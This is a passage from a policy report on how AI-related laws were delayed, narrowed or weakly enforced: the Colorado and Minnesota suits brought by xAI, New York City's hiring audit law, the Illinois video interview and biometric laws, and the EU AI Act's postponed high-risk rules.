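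The administration kept using Colorado as its example even after the state replaced its law. In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Federal pressure probably helped to produce that replacement, but it did not start the process. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the administration, but Polis and Weiser had wanted changes since June 2024, long before the executive order. Polis's working group proposed a start date of 1 January 2027 in the framework it published on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the postponement to that date. Any delay the lawsuit causes will come after that date, when the new duties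 have begun but the attorney general still cannot enforce them.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

xAI did much worse against a state that defended its law. Minnesota banned technology that generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The ban was to begin on 1 August 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that it restricted speech by content and was too broad. On 29 July it asked for an immediate temporary order to block the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Minnesota filed its opposition two days later.

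The judge refused that day. xAI had come to court three days before the law took effect and almost three months after it was signed, and he wrote that this delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, relying mainly on the same delay and finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* links this finding to the state's interest in protecting people from sexualised images. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI appealed the same day.

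Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), by a writer with little sympathy for xAI, says the ban has real problems and is not narrowly tailored. xAI had also sued in California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data. A district court refused an injunction there too, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026.

Of these three suits, only the one in Colorado stopped a state from enforcing its law, and xAI got that result without having to persuade a judge. In a contested hearing, it would have had to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. A judge could also have asked why it had waited almost two years after Polis signed the act. xAI could reasonably have answered that officials had kept promising to change the law, but the Minnesota ruling suggests that the delay could still have hurt its case.

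### Why Colorado did not fight

Colorado had little to gain from defending the 2024 act in the spring of 2026, because its leaders expected to replace it within weeks. If the state lost, the ruling could be used against bias laws in other states, and Colorado would probably have to pay xAI's legal fees. Agreeing to a stay changed almost nothing at first, because Weiser's office had already said it would not write rules or enforce the act until the legislature had finished and any new rules were complete.

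xAI could also quote the officials it was suing. Its complaint reproduces Weiser's remark from August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic". It also cites a letter of May 2025 in which Weiser, Polis, the mayor of Denver and three Colorado members of Congress asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027. Weiser would have had to defend in court, as a reasonable burden on business, a law that he had publicly said needed fixing.

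Fear of the Trump administration is a less convincing explanation for why Weiser would not fight the federal government over this act. By 8 September 2026 he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*.

A company can therefore delay a law without winning its case when the state is already rewriting that law. The delay may outlast the rewrite, as it has in Colorado. The legislature finished its rewrite in May, but the stay also covers the replacement, so the attorney general cannot enforce the new law until the court has heard xAI's request. His successor could ask the court to end the stay sooner, and would be defending a narrower act that almost every senator voted for.

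## Why has New York City's hiring audit law produced so few audits?

New York City has enforced its hiring audit law, at least in name, since July 2023, while Colorado's duties have never bound anyone in practice. Sixteen months later, researchers who looked for every public bias audit found 44 reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and those that publish a poor result give evidence to anyone who wants to sue them. The city department in charge mostly waited for complaints and received few. When state auditors phoned in test complaints, the city's hotline misdirected most of them.

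### Two postponements

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it entered the city's code in December, the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration. Its requirements were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Council assigned rulemaking and enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which licenses businesses and polices matters such as deceptive sales and delivery workers' pay. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the then commissioner told the Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources for the work. She said that nobody had defined a bias audit at the time.

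The department proposed its first rules in September 2022, little more than three months before the law was due to take effect. It held a hearing in November and revised the draft in December, according to CIO Dive. Less than three weeks before the start date, it postponed enforcement until 15 April 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022) reported. The department said it had received so many comments that it needed a second hearing, according to Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year*.

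The next round brought 46 comments. According to an analysis in *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of people who worked under the law in its first months, the commenters disagreed mainly about which tools the law should cover and how independent an auditor had to be. The department adopted final rules in April and moved the start again, to 5 July. It was still issuing guidance two business days before that date, according to Ray, Sislak and Freedberg's *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*.

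Employers had about nineteen months' notice that a law was coming, but only about three months with the final definition of the tools it covered. That may explain why few audits were ready in the summer of 2023, but it is a poor explanation for the shortage a year later.

### What an audit has to report

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 men and 40 women for interview. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67.

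American regulators call their 80 per cent warning line the "four-fifths rule". In this example, 48 women would have to pass to reach it. The rule is only a convention, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 may be able to justify its tool, and one with 0.85 can still lose a discrimination suit.

Because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, the employer need only publish its 0.67.

Many tools only produce a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, an auditor can use a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 110 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women score above the median, the scoring rates are 55% for men and 45% for women.

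| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for interview | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Scored above the median | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.82 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in both rows. The scoring rate gives a ratio above 0.8 because most of the gap between men and women is in the top quarter of scores, where this employer set its cut-off. An audit of scores can therefore follow the rules and still miss the gap that affects who gets an interview.

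Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require figures for age, disability or religion. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unstable. *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

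The notice to candidates must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It must also explain how to request another selection process, though the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

### Counting the audits

The city keeps no register of audits, so anyone counting them has to search employers' websites one by one. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies. In an earlier pilot search, *Null Compliance* found reports from 14 employers and from five software vendors that the law does not cover.

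They then ran the larger study that found 18 audits among 391 employers. They drew the 391 at random from a list they had compiled of 511 employers, mainly firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, their student investigators searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City. Of those, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

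The rate of about 5 per cent may be too high an estimate for employers of this kind, because the researchers added the employers from their pilot search to the list. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would have picked about 11 of them. That would leave only about seven audits among the other 380 employers, or roughly 2 per cent. The sample also leans towards firms that hire graduates for professional jobs, and use of the tools may differ in warehouses, shops and call centres.

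A year later, Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the public audits they could find as of early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or about ten of the largest American companies by revenue. The searches used different methods, so the counts do not give a reliable growth rate, but none found more than a few dozen reports in a city with hundreds of thousands of employers.

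Applicants also might not see a report that an employer had posted. Some employers put theirs in a page footer, and others in a list of careers questions or a downloadable file, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students looking for the reports clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits actually were audits.

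### Why a missing audit proves little

*Null Compliance* takes its title from the difference between finding no audit and finding a violation. It lists seven possible reasons why an employer might have nothing on its website, some of them legal. For example, the employer might have no automated hiring tool, have one outside the law's scope, or send its notices to applicants by email.

Other explanations for a missing audit would be breaches of the law. An employer may be using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or while still looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. It may have posted the report somewhere obscure, which probably breaks the requirement that the summary be clear and conspicuous. Outsiders would find it hard to tell all of these employers apart.

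Nobody outside the firms knows how many of the 391 employers use a covered tool, so outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used one, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

Employers' answers to researchers suggest that the law's scope accounts for much of the shortage. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no hiring software, but others could have relied on the department's definition of AEDT. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes that employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. One employer in the sample published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it did not consider the tool an AEDT. Only a small minority of the sample replied, though, and an employer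 that knew it was in breach had little reason to write back.

Some employers avoided the tools. One of the 26 told the researchers that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs based in New York City, to comply with the law. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, September 2024) reported that other employers in the city had also shied away from them, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

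For these employers, the lack of a posted audit is a sign that the law changed something. It is harder to tell whether applicants benefited, because a recruiter reading CVs can also favour men over women, and no law requires the employer to publish an impact ratio for the recruiter.

### Publishing can be the riskier choice

The audits that employers published look surprisingly good. *Null Compliance* collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

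If the auditors are right, employers are mostly publishing the good results and keeping the bad ones private. In one case that fits this closely, an employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not answer when the researchers asked why, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Auditors also have a commercial interest in saying that untested tools are often biased, and 16 of the 42 people invited agreed to be interviewed. Still, if tools often fail private audits, it would be odd for them to pass 98 per cent of the time in published ones unless employers were withholding bad results.

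A lawyer could easily advise an employer not to publish its audit. Suppose the audit finds an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. If the employer publishes, every rejected woman can see that figure, and so can the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination complaints. No federal agency has promised to spare employers that publish under a local law. If the employer doesn't publish, it risks a city fine only if somebody notices, and researchers put that fine at no more than $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Losing a discrimination suit can cost much more. The law therefore gives the strongest reason not to publish to the employers whose results applicants most need to see.

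A minimum ratio might have changed employers' incentives. If the law had forbidden ratios below 0.8, an employer could have published a ratio of 0.85 to prove that its tool was legal. But employers would also have had more reason to argue that the law didn't cover their tools, or to ask auditors to use whichever measure gave the higher ratio. As the example above shows, switching from selection rates to scoring rates can be enough to move a ratio across 0.8.

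Employers who wanted an audit also had trouble getting a good one. Most rent their software, and the vendor holds much of the data and the model. The law places no duties on vendors, partly because few are based in the city. An auditor hired by the employer therefore has no right to what the vendor holds. Auditors told the interviewers that getting data from employers and vendors was a serious obstacle. The rules help by letting employers that use the same product pool their data, provided each contributes its own. Some employers just posted the vendor's report, and the 18 audits in the *Null Compliance* sample included only 13 different documents.

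The interviewees did not agree on who counts as an auditor. The law requires an auditor to be independent and have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it sets no professional standard and creates no body to license or discipline auditors. The interviewees described four quite different roles as auditing, and an employer choosing among them in 2023 could not be sure that the city would accept the result.

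### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, made test calls and rechecked a set of bias audits that the department had already reviewed.

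The first problem was that the department relied on complaints to find violations. Timko and Schmidt describe the number of complaints as "extremely low", and Mayuga had told the Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number. The department had not looked into why the number was so low, though an official could take it as a sign that employers were following the law.

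The Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's hotline for public services, and posed as people with complaints about automated hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Operators sent many of them to other agencies, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls do not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools. The department's website did not explain how to file such a complaint.

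Before calling the hotline, an applicant must suspect that software scored her, know that the law exists and work out that it probably covers the tool. If three in four of the few people who call are then misdirected, a low complaint count gives almost no indication of how many employers break the law.

The second problem was the quality of the department's own checks. It had reviewed 32 companies whose audits appeared in lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department judged these cases without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting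 the city's technology office, although both were available.

The 32 companies were on the lists because they had published something, so the sample excluded any company that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The 17 possible violations therefore come from the more compliant end of the market. They are also the best evidence so far of weak enforcement. In 2024, *Null Compliance* could report only suspected breaches. By the end of 2025, government auditors had identified specific potential violations, though the department has not confirmed them.

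The *Null Compliance* researchers thought that the department could not look for breaches on its own, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the state Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used this power. The auditors are probably right about the law, since the department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each. They also suggested other places to look for breaches, such as federal discrimination cases that name a vendor of automated hiring tools or an employer that uses them.

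The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and staff training. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

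The department refused to study why complaints were so few, set up a process to find violations beyond complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations that the auditors had identified, although it said it might look at some of them. Its defence is circular, because a department that receives almost no complaints and seldom looks for violations itself will not find widespread non-compliance even if it exists. Its point about resources is fairer, because the Council had given a consumer agency a technical job without the staff to do it.

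### A new commissioner

Sam Levine took over the department around the start of 2026, under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. The mayor's budget plan for fiscal year 2027 gives the department about $78.5 million (Levine 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). At the end of May it had 409 staff and authority for 561, the most in its history, so more than a quarter of its posts were empty. The plan adds 181 posts by fiscal year 2029.

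The department has also set up a Research and Analytics Division to handle investigations that depend on data. The division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The department lacked this kind of capacity when it reviewed the 32 companies. The arithmetic behind an impact ratio is simple, but to check one, someone has to obtain the applicant data and know whether the auditor counted the right people.

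Levine has said he wants to regulate AI largely by enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, along with their pricing algorithms and customer-service chatbots.

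So far the department has focused on enforcing other laws. In his May testimony Levine listed about a dozen cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company, a car dealer and others, none of them under Local Law 144. Three were against employment agencies, which the law also covers, but those cases concerned worker exploitation, not software. No fine under the law seems to have become public by early December 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

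The department could use the promised interviews and demonstrations to test the claim that keeps most employers outside the law, which is that their recruiters make the decisions. An investigator could ask an employer to show how often its recruiters have interviewed someone the software ranked low. If they almost never have, the score probably outweighs everything else, and the employer needs an audit. But investigators would have to visit employers that have published nothing and drawn no complaint, and the department declined to organise that kind of search in 2025. Levine has more staff than his predecessor had and more interest in such work, but he has not said publicly whether he will do it.

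## What can Illinois's video interview law do without penalties?

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, provides for no fines, unlike New York City's hiring audit law, and gives applicants no express right to sue. No lawsuit or agency action under the act seems to have become public by early December 2026, so an employer that ignores it appears to risk very little. Employers that want to obey the act can use it as a checklist, and compliance services still list its duties, as J. J. Keller Compliance Network does in *AI workplace protections Illinois*.

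### What the act requires

Before the interview, an employer must notify the applicant, explain the software and get her consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented. However, the law does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview, so an applicant who refuses may no longer be considered for the job.

The employer may share her video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate her, which can include the software vendor. If she asks for deletion, the employer must delete the video and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same, including backups, and they must comply. The deletion rule in the Illinois Compiled Statutes refers only to the videos, so the employer can probably keep her score of 58. Deletion could also hurt her, because she might need the recording as evidence in a discrimination suit.

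LegiScan's *IL HB2557* describes an earlier version of the bill that required written notice, an information sheet and written consent. The enacted text requires notice, information and consent but does not require any of them to be in writing. If an applicant and a recruiter disagree about whether she was told about the software, there may be no document to settle it. Legislators made this change before passage, so it is not an example of a law being narrowed after it passed.

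The act also does not define "artificial intelligence." While the bill awaited the governor's signature, the law firm Hunton warned in *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that this could lead to inconsistent application. An employer whose software transcribes answers and counts keywords could argue that it doesn't use AI.

If the call-centre employer never mentions the software and the applicant finds out later, the act gives her no agency to complain to. Illinois courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that offers no other adequate remedy, but nobody seems to have tested that argument here. Even if a judge accepted it, she would have to show that the missing notice harmed her.

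### Three years without a report

In 2021 legislators amended the law to require employers that rely solely on the software to report figures on race and ethnicity to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by 31 December each year. By the following 1 July, the department must tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias.

The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity has had no data to analyse. Its director, Richards (2023), wrote that none had arrived for the year to November 2022, and Richards (2024) wrote the same about the following year. The department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) was the third in a row with no data.

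Perhaps no employer in Illinois relied solely on the software, or perhaps some did and didn't report it. The department's reports do not address which is true, and the act gives the department no means of finding out. The condition of relying solely on software is easy to avoid, since an employer whose recruiter watches a few borderline videos can say that a person was involved. As in New York, an employer that reports may hand over evidence of its own bias, but in Illinois an employer that doesn't report faces no fine.

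The reports cover race and ethnicity but not sex, so they also could not show that the software in the call-centre example passes 28 women for every 40 men.

### The suit against HireVue

Illinois has an older law that applicants can enforce themselves. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA, covers data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A company that collects this data must publish a policy on how long it keeps it and get the person's consent. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action*, a successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees.

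The fixed sums make a suit worth bringing even when nobody can measure the harm in dollars. A lawyer would have little interest in one applicant's $1,000 claim, but a class of 10,000 applicants would have a claim for $10 million.

Six Illinois residents brought such a suit against HireVue, a Utah company that sells video interview software, alleging that it had captured their face geometry without consent. HireVue argued in its defence that the 2020 video interview act should displace BIPA, because a specific law overrides a general one and the act deals with AI analysis of job applicants' videos. If the judge had agreed, the applicants would have lost their right to damages under BIPA because of a law that has no penalties.

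Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected the argument in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024). He found that a company can owe duties under both laws despite their different rules on consent and retention, and that nothing in the newer act showed an intention to repeal part of the older one. He also held that the court had jurisdiction over HireVue, which is based in Utah, because it had knowingly sold its software to a company with headquarters in Illinois. BIPA therefore applied directly to a vendor, whereas the video interview act puts its main duties on employers.

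The judge dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from the applicants' biometric data, because selling software is not the same as selling the data. He let the claims about consent, retention policy and disclosure go ahead. At that stage he had to assume the applicants' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the software had scanned anyone's face.

That question could have ended most of the case. Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reported HireVue's claim that nine of the ten interviews at issue had collected no visual data. A former HireVue executive declared that only one of the six plaintiffs had taken an interview that used its AI assessments. No court resolved the dispute. The three remaining applicants dropped the suit in January 2026, two months after Daniel refused to dismiss a revised complaint, according to Bloomberg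 Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

BIPA is also a poor substitute for a law on hiring decisions, because an applicant can win under it even if the software was fair, and she has no BIPA claim if biased software worked only from a transcript of her answers.

### The 2024 cut in damages

Employers' largest risk under BIPA came from fingerprint time clocks, not job interviews. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that each scan of an employee's finger was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out 250 days a year for four years would have made 2,000 scans, which would amount to $2 million in damages at the rate for negligent violations. Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (2026) puts White Castle's potential liability at up to $17 billion.

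White Castle had warned of "annihilative" damages. The court replied that changing the law was a job for the legislature, according to Constangy's *After 16 years, BIPA is amended to limit potential damages for violations*. The next year, both houses passed an amendment by overwhelming majorities, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment Into Law* (2024), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 2 August 2024.

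Under the amendment, an employee can recover at most once for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. This cuts the time-clock claim from $2 million to $1,000, though the employee may recover a second time if the employer also disclosed the data unlawfully. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases that were already pending in 2024. The decision reversed three lower-court rulings and had consequences worth billions of dollars for Illinois employers, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

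The sequence suggests that a law people can enforce attracts pressure to weaken it. BIPA stood for about sixteen years before legislators limited its damages, the year after a court ruling made them potentially ruinous. But the court had practically invited the change, and a law that awards one worker $2 million for using a time clock would probably have needed fixing even without lobbying.

The legislature also cut much less than Colorado's did. BIPA kept its main duties and the right to sue, so the amendment does not meet the definition of narrowing. The amendment made little difference to someone who recorded a single video interview, because she had only one collection to sue over. Class actions continued. The National Law Review reports that in October 2025 a court approved an $8.75 million settlement over the alleged collection of face or voice models from about 660,000 students. The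 settlement comes to about $13 per student before legal fees.

### The newer law on AI in employment

In August 2024, the same month it limited BIPA damages, Illinois enacted HB 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main discrimination law. The amendment took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. Unlike the video interview act, it covers AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions, with or without video.

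*Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes HB 3773's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The call-centre software almost certainly qualifies. The law prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits such as race. Employers must also tell applicants and staff when they use AI for employment decisions.

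The amendment has no enforcement scheme of its own. According to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a person can sue in circuit court or use the state's existing process for discrimination charges, which the Department of Human Rights and the Human Rights Commission handle. JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* says a successful complainant can receive whatever relief is "necessary to make the complainant whole".

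This gives the applicant a real remedy if she can show that the software rejected women disproportionately and cost her the job. It does much less for her if the employer only failed to mention the software, because HB 3773 has no equivalent of BIPA's $1,000 and she may be able to prove almost no loss from a missing notice. Even so, the law firm Epstein Becker Green warns in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers may try to exploit a missing notice even where there was no discrimination.

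The contents of the notice are unsettled. The legislature told the Department of Human Rights to write rules on when and how employers must give it. The department discussed a draft with interested groups only a few weeks before the law took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law*. It formally proposed rules on 15 May 2026, four and a half months after the law took effect. An employer would have had to name the product and its developer, the decision affected, the purpose of using AI, the categories of personal data and the types of job involved.

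The department withdrew the proposal on 2 June and cancelled the hearing planned for 10 June, citing the need to work with other state agencies (Ogletree, 2026). By about September it had published no new draft or timetable, according to Epstein Becker Green. Employers must still give notice, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out, but they have to guess what will satisfy the duty.

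### Why the 2020 act started on time

The video interview act may have taken effect on time because employers could ignore it without penalty, so they had little reason to spend money on delaying it. BIPA's history offers some support, since its main duties barely changed over sixteen years and legislators acted only when the cost of violating them rose sharply. The explanation is also consistent with the one substantial amendment to the video interview act, which added a duty.

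The rival explanation is that the act met little resistance because it covered a small, new practice. Even a law with heavy fines might have met little resistance if few employers used AI to analyse interviews. HireVue's court filings support this explanation, because the company said most of its customers did not buy the AI assessments, which were an optional extra. But this is one vendor's account, given while it was trying to escape a lawsuit, and it does not show how common the practice was in Illinois in 2019. The three years without reports fit both explanations equally well.

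The act was also easy to start on time because it set out employers' duties in a few paragraphs and no agency had to write anything first. New York postponed its law twice while a department worked on definitions, and the EU was waiting for technical standards.

HB 3773 is the best evidence that a law need not be harmless to start on time. It applies to far more employers than the video interview act, and people can sue over it, yet Illinois let it take effect on schedule before its rules were ready. It is less demanding than Colorado's act, though, because it requires no impact assessments or risk programmes and largely applies existing discrimination law to new tools. Illinois legislators have since passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

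The lack of penalties probably explains what happened after 2020 better than it explains why the act took effect on time. The act's small scale or simple drafting could also explain the timing, but neither would explain why a rejected applicant who never heard about the software still has no obvious place to complain.

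## Why did the European Union postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The European Union postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards, official guidelines and national authorities that firms needed were not ready. Illinois had a smaller version of this problem, but let its law on AI in employment take effect before the state had finished the rules on notice. EU legislators instead delayed the rules for hiring software by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The same amendment cut some duties and added others. The later date also exempts more existing software from the rules entirely.

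### A law in stages

The AI Act gave firms the most time to prepare for its heaviest duties. The first bans took effect in February 2025, along with a requirement that firms ensure their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. The high-risk rules were due to apply later, on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

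The high-risk stage needed more preparation because legislators wrote its requirements in general terms. The vendor of the call-centre software has to check for bias and make the tool accurate, but the act does not specify how to measure bias or how accurate the tool must be. Harmonised standards can supply the methods. A vendor may comply without them, but it then loses the presumption of compliance and has to convince the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

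Each member state also had to name authorities to enforce the act and to approve the private bodies that check some systems before sale. The shortage of approved bodies mattered little for hiring software, because among stand-alone systems only biometric ones, such as face recognition, currently need an outside check. It mattered more to firms whose products cannot go on sale without that check.

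### Late standards, guidelines and authorities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, more than a year before the act's text was final. The Commission did not update the order to match the final text until June 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up work on the standards, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the usual final vote. Even with these shortcuts, the boards were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, so nobody could reasonably expect the full set of standards by 2 August 2026.

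Just before that date, on 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and controls its work on an AI system. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a published standard gives a firm the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Portail-Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, reports that the responsible committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The 18 are a poor measure of readiness because they include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

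The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A week before the deadline, a senior official, Renate Nikolay, signalled a delay, saying the guidance had to provide legal certainty (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), less than eleven weeks before the rules were due to start. It has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

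Even then, the guidelines will not bind anyone. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The draft can help the call-centre vendor decide whether its tool is high-risk, but guidelines on how to meet the requirements will come separately.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and notify the Commission of their penalties, and many missed the deadline. Official sources give no clear count. Foxxe Labs' *European Parliament Votes Today on Critical EU AI Act Delays*, an unofficial and fairly weak source, reported that 8 of 27 countries had named authorities by late March 2026. If that is roughly right, most member states were by then almost eight months late.

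### From a floating date to a fixed one

Talk of a delay was already public in 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that firms needed standards and guidelines before the AI Act began to apply, according to a newsletter by Smith. That autumn the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying digital laws and received 513 responses. Businesses and public authorities told the Commission that the timetable for the high-risk rules was their main worry about the act.

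On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would delay the start of the high-risk rules until it decided that standards or other support were ready (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The duties would begin after a further transition period. If the Commission never made that decision, they would still begin on final dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

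If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, starting a six-month preparation period, the call-centre vendor would have learned only in March that its duties would begin on 1 September. A floating date would also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly if they wanted a later start.

Parliament preferred fixed dates. Its committees backed the postponement by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. On 26 March the full chamber agreed by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reason for fixing the dates. Parliament chose the Commission's final dates, which ruled out an earlier start.

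Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the two had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products. They reached a deal early on 7 May, which left less than three months to make it law.

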